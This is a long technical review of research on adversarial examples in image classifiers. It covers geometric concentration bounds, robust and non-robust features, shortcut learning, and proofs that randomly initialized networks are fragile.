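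This theorem has two further limits. It counts any change of label as a success, even when the altered image really belongs to the new class, so some of the examples it guarantees are not adversarial in the usual sense. It is also weak for the L-infinity norm. At the common CIFAR10 budget of 8/255, the formula's lower bound on the probability is negative, so it guarantees nothing. A tighter version helps only for classes that take up a very small part of the cube.

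### Errors in random noise

Adding noise with a known distribution avoids the question of how photographs are distributed. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made many copies of a single image and added Gaussian noise to each. The noisy copies meet the assumptions of the isoperimetric inequality exactly, so if a network misclassifies some of them, most of the copies must lie near an error.

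The inequality covers the noisy copies but not the clean image they were made from. For the clean image, Ford and colleagues compared networks with a linear classifier, for which the same formula gives the exact distance to the nearest error. If a linear classifier gets 1% of copies wrong under noise with standard deviation 0.1, its nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image, while the noise has a typical length of 5.54. Random noise can thus be over 20 times as long as the adversarial change and still cause an error only 1% of the time, which is consistent with how little harm it does.

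Networks trained on CIFAR10 and ImageNet mostly followed the linear prediction. For example, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle". The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024. Training on noisy images also moderately improved resistance to attack, and adversarial training improved accuracy in noise. The one clear exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network that withstood small attacks but did no better than before in noise. For clean images, then, the link between accuracy in noise and resistance to attack holds for many networks but not all.

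Where the link holds, adversarial examples are about as close as the error rate in noise would suggest, but it is still unclear why that error rate is so high. Even a network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR10 images classified only 77.5% of new ones correctly, compared with 99.9% in training.

### How spread out real images are

Gilmer and colleagues already doubted that their bound explained the errors of real image classifiers. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with a slightly lower error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so high-dimensional geometry did not prevent it from being about five times as robust.

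Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues turned this into a general method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They searched for a region that contains at least a given share of the images but gains as few others as possible when expanded by the attacker's budget. For L-infinity attacks, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR10, a region covering 14.2% of test images grew to 29.2% at a budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a similar ordinary error rate, 12.7%, but attacks raised it to 53%, so concentration can account for only part of that network's vulnerability. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the region grew to 8.3% and the network's error rate under attack was 10.7%, a much smaller gap than on CIFAR10.

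These figures are upper estimates of what geometry imposes, since a better search might find an error region that grows even less. But known training methods may be unable to produce a classifier whose errors fall in such a region.

To test the effect of resolution, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the limit on robustness grows in proportion to the L2 norm of the images, so the added dimensions make no real difference to how robust the best classifier could be. Ordinary training still produced more fragile classifiers at larger sizes, which they attribute to the training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR10 photographs, which have 3,072 values. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, so the complexity of the images seems to matter more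 than the number of dimensions.

Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that copying pixels cannot add. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank such photographs to a series of smaller sizes. As resolution rose, the volume that each class occupied shrank exponentially relative to the whole space. This contradicts the assumption behind the impossibility theorems and is also what robustness requires. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class concentrates nearly all its probability in a very small volume. Yet attacks became easier as resolution rose, both for standard networks and for ones built to be robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the architecture is responsible.

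The small number of ways photographs seem to vary also weakens the geometric argument. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the photographs in one CIFAR10 class vary in only 10 to 20 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, a typical point in the Gaussian example is 4.5 from the origin, so an error 2.3 away is about half as far as the origin and no longer surprisingly close. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also judges that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

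### Whether the classes are far enough apart

Robustness would still be impossible if images of different classes were so close together that an attacker's allowed changes could turn one into another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the smallest L-infinity distance between training images with different labels in four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

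| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last two rows leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset, half the smallest distance between classes, $r$, exceeds the budget, which is enough for a robust and accurate classifier to exist. One such classifier assigns each image to the class with the closest member. An attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the label stays the same.

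However, this classifier needs to know every possible member of each class, and a training set contains only a sample. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not prove separation for the whole distribution, but argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since they found none between the test and training images either. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) responded to a later paper that also claimed separation, arguing that datasets probably look well separated because they are small. Some cats look like dogs, even if few of them appear in the data.

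High dimension strengthens this reply. Suppose two classes both follow the Gaussian distribution from the earlier example. No classifier can tell them apart, but two random points are typically about 78 apart, so a sample of any practical size would appear perfectly separated. A gap between samples is therefore weak evidence about the classes themselves. People's ability to label these photographs consistently is better evidence that the classes differ by more than a few brightness levels per pixel.

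The separation result is also compatible with the concentration measured on CIFAR10, which implies at least 29% error under attack. That bound assumes a classifier that misclassifies about 14% of ordinary images, while the classifier in the proof misclassifies none. Neither result rules out a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in other data, and theorists have constructed distributions that have one.

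### Human vision as a counterexample

People see the same high-dimensional images as networks do, and the change that makes GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon has no obvious effect on human viewers. This suggests that geometry alone does not make such errors unavoidable, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, researchers usually define the correct label as the one a person would give. People make no errors by that definition, so theorems that assume a nonzero error rate do not apply to them. Second, nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so no one has searched for human errors the way PGD searches for a network's.

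Researchers can show people images designed to fool networks, which is a transfer attack. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues found that such changes shifted the answers of people who saw each picture only briefly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found a bias when people chose which of two altered pictures looked more like a given class. These shifts in the balance of people's answers are much weaker than the confident errors of networks. They show that human vision is not completely immune, but they don't show how much a direct attack could achieve.

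Salvatore and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%, and measured in how many directions the resulting images varied. For a standard CIFAR10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs by the same measure. If each class region fills nearly the whole space, every image lies close to every class, even though the photographs occupy very little of that space. This could explain why attacks get easier while the data become more tightly clustered.

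Their figure for human perception is less certain because it comes from the photographs in the dataset, not from tests on people. People also recognize cats in drawings and through heavy noise, so the set of images they would call cats must be larger than the set of cat photographs. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts. But adversarial training could produce the same correlation if it shrank the regions as a side effect of making the network robust.

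## Fragile and spurious features in the data

High-dimensional geometry allows much more robust classifiers than ordinary training produces, so something else, possibly the data, must lead training to fragile ones. Photographs contain many patterns that correlate with the correct label, and training only for accuracy does not favor the patterns a person would use. If a network relies on faint patterns, an attacker can reverse them with faint changes to the image.

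### Three kinds of feature

A *feature* is any number that a classifier can compute from an input, such as the amount of green in a photograph. A *robust* feature still predicts the label after an attacker slightly alters the image. A *non-robust* feature predicts the label on unaltered images, including new ones, but a small change to the image can make it predict the wrong label. A *spurious* feature correlates with the label in the training data but has no stable connection to it. For example, a network may learn to associate cows with grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

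A feature can be non-robust, spurious, both or neither. These invented examples are for a network that recognizes cows:

| Feature | Predicts the label on new photographs from the same source | Survives a small change to every pixel | Survives a change of setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cow's outline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A faint texture in its coat | Yes | No | Yes |
| A grassy background | Yes | Yes | No |
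| Faint noise from the one camera that took the cow pictures | Yes | No | No |

In a photo of a cow, grass that fills half the picture is a spurious feature but a robust one, because changing each pixel by a few brightness levels cannot turn the grass into sand. The cow's coat texture is a valid feature on any background, but an attacker can overwrite it with changes that small.

Ordinary training rewards all four features equally. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) explains in causal terms that the causes of a label still predict it after someone intervenes on the surroundings, while shortcuts may not, but both raise accuracy on the training distribution. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, stresses that non-robust features are useful predictors by the standard tests. People may miss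 these features because their eyesight is not sharp enough or because the patterns are spread across the whole image.

### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple model in which non-robust features make a classifier both accurate and fragile. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, $x_1$, which equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the numbers work out as follows:

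1. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time.
2. The average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time, which beats the strong feature.
3. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 shifts every weak feature by $-0.06y$. The average now has mean $-0.03y$, and its sign is right only 0.13% of the time.

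The shift is small compared with the random variation in each weak feature and far too small to reverse the strong feature. Many small changes add up, as in the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, but here the data also explain the weights, because a classifier is more accurate when it spreads its weight over the weak features.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that no other classifier escapes the problem. If a classifier has an ordinary error rate of $e$ and the attacker's budget is at least $2\eta$, then

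$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

The proof uses the fact that the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Let $q$ be the probability that the classifier follows the strong feature when the weak ones point the other way, and $r$ the probability that it goes against both when they agree. On ordinary inputs, following a misleading strong feature is an error, and so is going against both when both are right, so

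$$e = (1-p)\,q + p\,r$$

After the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class. The classifier is right if it follows a correct strong feature, or if it goes against both kinds of feature when both are wrong, so its accuracy is $pq + (1-p)r$. This is at most $e \cdot p/(1-p)$ whenever $p \ge 0.5$, which proves the bound.

For $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19e$, so a classifier that is 99% accurate can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. More data would not raise this limit, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is in the distribution itself. For a linear classifier with $\eta$ at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, slightly more than in the example, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% with one. Adversarial training favours robustness by putting all the weight on the strong feature, which gives 95% accuracy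 with or without an attack.

### How well the model fits real images

Real networks show a similar trade-off. On CIFAR10, Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary network correctly classified 92.2% of clean images but none under attack with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 41.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 79.6%. Training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images gave 84.7% clean accuracy and 37.6% robust accuracy. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, however, adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy.

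Tsipras and colleagues ran a more direct test with a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 5s from 7s. Against an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$, a pixel helps only if its average correlation with the label is roughly $\varepsilon$ or more. Ordinary training gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels, whereas adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Adversarial training also reduced the sum of the weights' absolute values from 41 to 14. The researchers then trained a classifier in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. This is good evidence that weak features contribute to vulnerability, since removing them helped without a change to the training method. But the classifier was linear, and a single pixel predicts very little in photographs.

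Visual evidence from deep networks suggests that ordinary and adversarially trained networks rely on different features, though it does not identify those features. The gradient of an ordinary network with respect to the image looks like noise, while that of an adversarially trained network follows edges and other visible structure. When a large change to an image fools an adversarially trained network, the image often looks like the new class to people too.

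The theorem may still not apply to photographs. It requires an attack that makes one class look like the other, and the gaps between classes measured by Yang and colleagues suggest that the usual budgets are too small for such an attack. If so, the data do not force a trade-off, but non-robust features can still cause the fragility. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-dimensional example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and robust, but ordinary training finds another that is just as accurate and relies on a non-robust feature.

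Dohmatob and Bietti found another trade-off that persists with unlimited data, this time in networks that predict a number, which was a quadratic function of the input. As the networks grew large, their test error and their sensitivity to the input, each measured relative to the true function, added up to 1. A network too small to learn the whole function was therefore less sensitive but also less accurate. Some sensitivity is justified here, though, because the correct output itself changes with the input.

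### Training on "robust" images

Ilyas and colleagues defined these terms for features in general, so that they could test the idea on photographs. They scale each feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is *useful* if its average agreement with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, is positive. It is *robustly useful* if the agreement stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input:

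$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a perturbation budget of 0.06 reduces the strong feature's agreement with the label from 0.90 to 0.84. The same budget reduces each weak feature's agreement from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features are useful but non-robust.

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the non-robust ones. In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues instead let an adversarially trained network decide what to keep:

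1. Take a CIFAR10 training image and record the activity it produces in the network's last layer before the output.
2. Start from a second training image, picked at random, and adjust its pixels for 1,000 steps until it produces nearly the same activity.
3. Give the result the label of the first image.

The features that the network uses should now match the label. Any other features come from the second image and should be unrelated to the label, assuming that the adjustment does not disturb them. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified images. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. The budgets are L2 norms, and a budget of 0.5 changes each value by about two brightness levels if spread evenly.

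| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on "robust" images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the "robust" images therefore produced a partly robust network. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps did not noticeably reduce the 48.2%, and the result held for other architectures. The control shows that constructing images this way does not by itself create robustness.

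This experiment passes the intervention test for a cause because it changed the data and kept the training method the same. It counts against any claim that gradient descent or a particular architecture produces fragile networks regardless of the data. But the change to the data was broad and carried over information from an adversarially trained network. Much of the vulnerability also remained. Under the larger attack, robust accuracy was less than a third of what adversarial training achieved. Part of the gap arose because the new training images differed from the test images. On unseen images built in the same "robust" way, accuracy under the smaller attack was 62.5%.

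### Training on images that look mislabelled

The second experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain information about the real classes. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, chose a wrong target label for each training image, and used PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR10, to alter the image so that the network would give that label. They stored each altered image with its target label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels.

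They chose each target class at random for one dataset. For the other, they used the next class in the list, so they altered a picture of a dog towards "frog" and labelled it "frog". They then trained a new network on each dataset and tested it on clean images with their true labels.

| Training set | CIFAR10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
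| Altered images, label of the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing among the ten CIFAR10 classes would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most surprising because every image in that dataset looks mislabeled to a person. A network that learned to associate visible dogs with the label "frog" would classify clean images of dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The new network must have learned to recognize frogs from the small changes, and what it learned also worked on clean images of frogs. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the same network against the shifted labels, it got only 16.2%, so it relied more on the small changes than on the visible animals.

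They repeated the experiment with changes designed to fool an adversarially trained network. The new network's accuracy was 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, which suggests that these changes contained little useful information. The original result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where accuracy was 44% for the next-class labels and 55% for the random ones.

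These results are hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's view that overfitting causes adversarial examples. If the attack exploited chance patterns found only in the training sample, learning those patterns would not help a new network classify new photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also showed how training could give large weights to such features, using two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a common covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it gives large weights to directions in which the data vary little. Suppose one coordinate has means ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another has means ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40, so an input at the positive mean scores 5, and moving its second coordinate by 0.2 can reduce the score to −3. The large weight on the second coordinate improves accuracy on ordinary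 data, but the attacker measures changes by Euclidean length, which ignores how much the data vary in each direction. For a given total variance, this mismatch is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. Adversarial training acts as if the data varied more in every direction, which reduces the classifier's reliance on the second coordinate.

### Shared features as an explanation of transfer

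If non-robust features are a property of the data, two networks trained on different samples from the same source will probably learn similar ones. An attack that reverses these features to fool one network should then also fool the other. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, shifting all the weak features fools any classifier that relies on their average, regardless of which sample it was trained on.

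Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation on five architectures. They trained each one on the next-class dataset made with a ResNet-50. They also measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of each architecture. The architectures that learned most from the dataset were also the most vulnerable to transferred attacks. This fits the explanation, but five architectures is a small sample, and a general resemblance to ResNet-50 could produce both effects. A rival explanation attributes transfer to the geometry of how networks store features.

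### Adversarial examples that are not features

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the mislabelling experiment.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, then constructed attacks for which the experiment fails. The attack searches for a change that makes one network $f$ give the target label while ten other networks $f_i$, trained from different random starting weights, keep the correct one. It minimizes

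$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR10, the results were:

| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it targets | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the altered images, true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after training on the altered images, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

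Nakkiran's attack succeeded just as often against the network it targeted, but its changes rarely transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on the changed images learned almost nothing about the true classes. Adversarial examples that involve shared features and ones that don't therefore exist around the same images. PGD tends to find the first kind because its gradient points partly towards the target class. We can rule out causes specific to one network only for the examples that transfer.

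Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this result in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They claim only that useful non-robust features exist and cause some of the vulnerability, so fixing overfitting and other defects would not remove all of it. They add that Nakkiran's examples support the link between features and transfer, because the two disappeared together. They also emphasize that their own network preferred the hidden features to the visible ones. That preference depends on the attack, since in the PGD column above the new network followed the visible animals (40.4%) more often than the hidden changes (23.7%).

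Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise without non-robust features. In this second example, each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 plus a little noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then fooled it on almost every test image, whereas stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Overfitting to wrong labels was enough to make the network vulnerable, much as overfitting was when Tanay and Griffin added pure noise images to their training set.

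The formal definition also has a weakness. Any robust feature becomes non-robust if one adds a quantity that is zero on all real images but that an attacker can change. Every dataset then contains "non-robust features", so Nakkiran considers the definition empty. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes similar "contaminated" features, which combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows these, but argue that the next-class experiment rules them out as an explanation. An attack on a contaminated feature would change only the useless part, so a network trained on the result would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the definition suggests.

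### Other explanations for the mislabelling result

In the random-label dataset, robust features can also help predict the labels. A small change cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift the feature slightly towards the target, which is a usable clue when the labels are otherwise unrelated to the images. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect by giving a linear classifier only ten provably robust features. Trained on the random-label dataset, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images, so robust features explain some of the 63.3%. A deeper network might have extracted more. The same test on the next-class dataset gave 6.8%, which is below chance, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the original accuracy on that dataset.

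In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the adversarial changes matter at all. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test set, and collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified. A new network trained on only these unaltered images, with the first network's wrong labels, reached 49.7% on the test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on these labelled pictures recognized 91% of real digits. Wallace describes both experiments as *distillation*, which means training one network to imitate another. This works because even the wrong labels carry information about what the first network learned.

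This weakens any argument that infers directly from wrong-looking labels that the changes contain features. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the second network would do badly on real images unless the features passed between the networks were useful. They also point to Nakkiran's dataset, where the labels agree with the first network's answers just as well but a new network learns almost nothing about the true classes. Consistent labels are therefore not enough to teach a network the true classes, and the content of the adversarial changes also matters.

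Later theory explains how the changes could contain this information. When a linear classifier is trained by gradient descent starting from zero weights, its final weights are a weighted sum of the training images, with opposite signs for the two classes. A change along these weights is therefore a faint blend of images from the target class minus images from the other class. If a new classifier is trained on changed images with random labels, the original images tend to cancel out in its weighted sum, but the changes accumulate because they always match their labels. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) extended this reasoning to networks with one hidden layer in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, assuming that the training images are at right angles to one another, which is not exactly true of photographs.

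In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute how useful non-robust features are. Non-robust features that worked well for predicting labels were of little use in other kinds of training, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image, while ordinary and robust features remained useful. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training objective. They also found that networks trained on "robust" images had little robustness against a stronger set of attacks, which casts doubt on how much the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues achieved. Neither finding contradicts the mislabelling result, since training an image classifier to predict labels encourages it to use any feature that helps.

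### Spurious features and shortcut learning

*Shortcut learning* means relying on a spurious feature that is easier to learn than the intended one. Image backgrounds are the standard example, and researchers have found shortcuts in medical, judicial and face-recognition systems. A network that relies on a shortcut can be accurate on average but no better than chance on cases where it is missing or misleading.

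LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that training can lead to this outcome even when the data contain a perfect rule. Every input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1:

- The correct label is $y = -x_1x_2$, so it is +1 exactly when the first two numbers differ. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function, and neither number predicts the label by itself.
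- The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of cases.
- The remaining numbers are random.

They trained a two-layer ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on a small batch of examples at a time. Each batch contained new examples, so the network could not memorize its data. An earlier result showed that, without a shortcut, XOR can be learned from a number of examples only slightly more than proportional to $d$. With a sufficiently reliable shortcut, the network fails when trained on about the same number of examples. As $d$ grows, its accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it does not.

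The proof shows that in a very short first phase of training, each neuron's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output. The two then reinforce each other, and the shortcut weight grows exponentially. Eventually the network classifies nearly all examples correctly by a wide margin, so the loss is small and the gradients shrink. The small gradients do little to train the network on XOR, and the XOR weights stay suppressed.

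The theorem assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, when the share is fixed, the network eventually learns XOR too but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. The result therefore applies best to datasets with almost no counterexamples, such as cow photographs that nearly all show grass.

### Whether removing spurious features makes networks more robust

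Removing spurious features should lower adversarial vulnerability only if they are also non-robust. In the XOR example, a classifier that relies on the shortcut changes its answer when $x_3$ moves from ±1 to 0. The correct rule changes its answer when either $x_1$ or $x_2$ moves to 0. Both changes have size 1 in the L-infinity and L2 norms. Replacing the shortcut with the correct rule would therefore greatly improve accuracy on the exceptions, but would not make the classifier harder to fool with small changes.

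In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, removing a spurious feature can do harm, because the strong feature need not be the valid one. Suppose the strong feature is a grassy background, and the 10,000 weak features together form a valid coat texture. Without the background, a classifier has only the weak features, and the attack makes these look exactly like the other class, so its accuracy under this attack equals its ordinary error rate. If the strong feature is instead the cow's outline and the weak features are camera noise, removing the noise raises the best classifier's accuracy under this attack to 95%.

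The same example suggests that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on shortcuts. If the background is the strong feature, an adversarially trained classifier would ignore the valid texture and rely entirely on the grass. It would be 95% accurate on the original distribution, but only 50% accurate if cows became equally common on grass and sand. The ordinary classifier would still be 99.87% accurate because it uses only the texture.

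*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) proves that, in linear regression, adversarial training with L2 budgets increases reliance on spurious features. With L-infinity budgets, it does so when the spurious feature is larger in scale than the valid one. The paper's tests on image classifiers also show that adversarially trained networks can depend more on backgrounds than networks trained normally. Higher robust accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network has stopped using shortcuts.

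## Random initial weights

Nakkiran's attack fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. Features that all the networks learn from the data cannot explain such examples, but the starting weights might. Before training, software sets a network's weights to random numbers, a step called *random initialization*. Theorists have proved that a randomly initialized network is already fragile, so the effect of the starting weights depends on how much of that fragility survives training.

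### Why an untrained network is fragile

Take a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $k$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\psi(w_1 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k\psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The sign of $f(x)$ decides between two classes. The weights $w_j$ of each neuron $j$ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/d$, each $a_j$ is +1 or −1 at random, and $\psi$ is the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, explain the fragility by comparing sizes for an input of length $\sqrt{d}$, whose individual values are around 1:

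1. The output is also around 1, because the random signs make most of the $k$ terms cancel.
2. The gradient of the output with respect to the input has a length of around 1.
3. The gradient hardly changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to $\sqrt{d}$.
4. A step of length about 1 along the gradient therefore changes the output by about 1, which is enough to reverse its sign.

The step is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length. For a colour image with 150,528 values, that is roughly a quarter of one percent.

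Bubeck and colleagues proved that a single gradient step is enough to produce an adversarial example. They regard this as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow's linear explanation. With ReLU neurons, the attacker can also step along $a_1w_1 + \dots + a_kw_k$. This direction does not depend on the input, so it works for different images.

An untrained network has not yet learned to classify inputs correctly, so these results concern flips in the sign of its output, not adversarial examples in the strict sense. They matter because training starts from this state.

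### How the proofs became more general

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the earliest of these results for L2 changes. They assumed that each layer has far fewer neurons than the one before. The gradient's length then stays above a minimum everywhere near the input, so an attacker who follows the gradient in small steps changes the output steadily until its sign flips. This happens within a distance of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors.

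The input can be any fixed image. Concentration theorems blame the way data spread out in high dimensions, but this result holds for any distribution of data, including data that some other classifier could handle robustly. Later papers removed restrictions on the network:

- Bubeck and colleagues removed the requirement that layers shrink, for networks with one hidden layer. For ReLU neurons, their proof covers widths from somewhat more than $d$ up to a limit that grows almost exponentially with a power of $d$.
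- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the restriction to one hidden layer. Their networks can have any fixed depth, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another.
- Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, dropped the remaining condition on width and allowed activation functions other than the ReLU.
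- Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* removed the assumption that every neuron in the first layer connects to the whole input. In a convolutional layer, the network applies one small set of weights at every position in the image.

The last paper also has a much simpler proof, but it shows only that a harmful change exists, not how to find one.

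### Daniely's proof

The simplest case has *odd* activation functions, which satisfy $\psi(-t) = -\psi(t)$, as the hyperbolic tangent does. The network has no offsets. The argument runs as follows:

1. **Rotation symmetry.** Rotating all the random first-layer weights together gives a set of weights that was just as likely. Feeding a fixed image to a random network is therefore equivalent to feeding a randomly rotated image to a fixed network. The rotated image is a random point on a sphere whose radius is the image's length.
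2. **Balance.** Because the activation functions are odd, $f(-x) = -f(x)$. The positive and negative regions therefore cover equal shares of the sphere.
3. **Isoperimetry.** Expanding either region slightly makes it cover almost the whole sphere. A random point is therefore very likely to lie close to both regions, and so close to a point where the output has the opposite sign.

The argument relies on the randomness of the weights, so it does not require the data to be spread over the sphere. It therefore avoids the main objection to the concentration theorems, which is that photographs do not meet the theorems' assumptions.

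For a fully connected first layer and an even number of inputs $d$, Daniely proves that, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, either the output is exactly zero or its sign changes within a distance of

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d-2}}\,\|x\|$$

Here $\tau$ is a number we choose, and a larger $\tau$ increases both the probability and the distance. With 150,528 inputs and $\tau = 12$, the distance is $12/388$, or about 3.1% of the input's length, and the probability is $1 - 2e^{-4.5}$, or about 98%. For an image whose values are around half of full brightness, a 3.1% change spread evenly alters each value by about four levels out of 255. The guarantee is much weaker for small images. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR10 image, the same $\tau$ gives a distance of 22% of the input's length.

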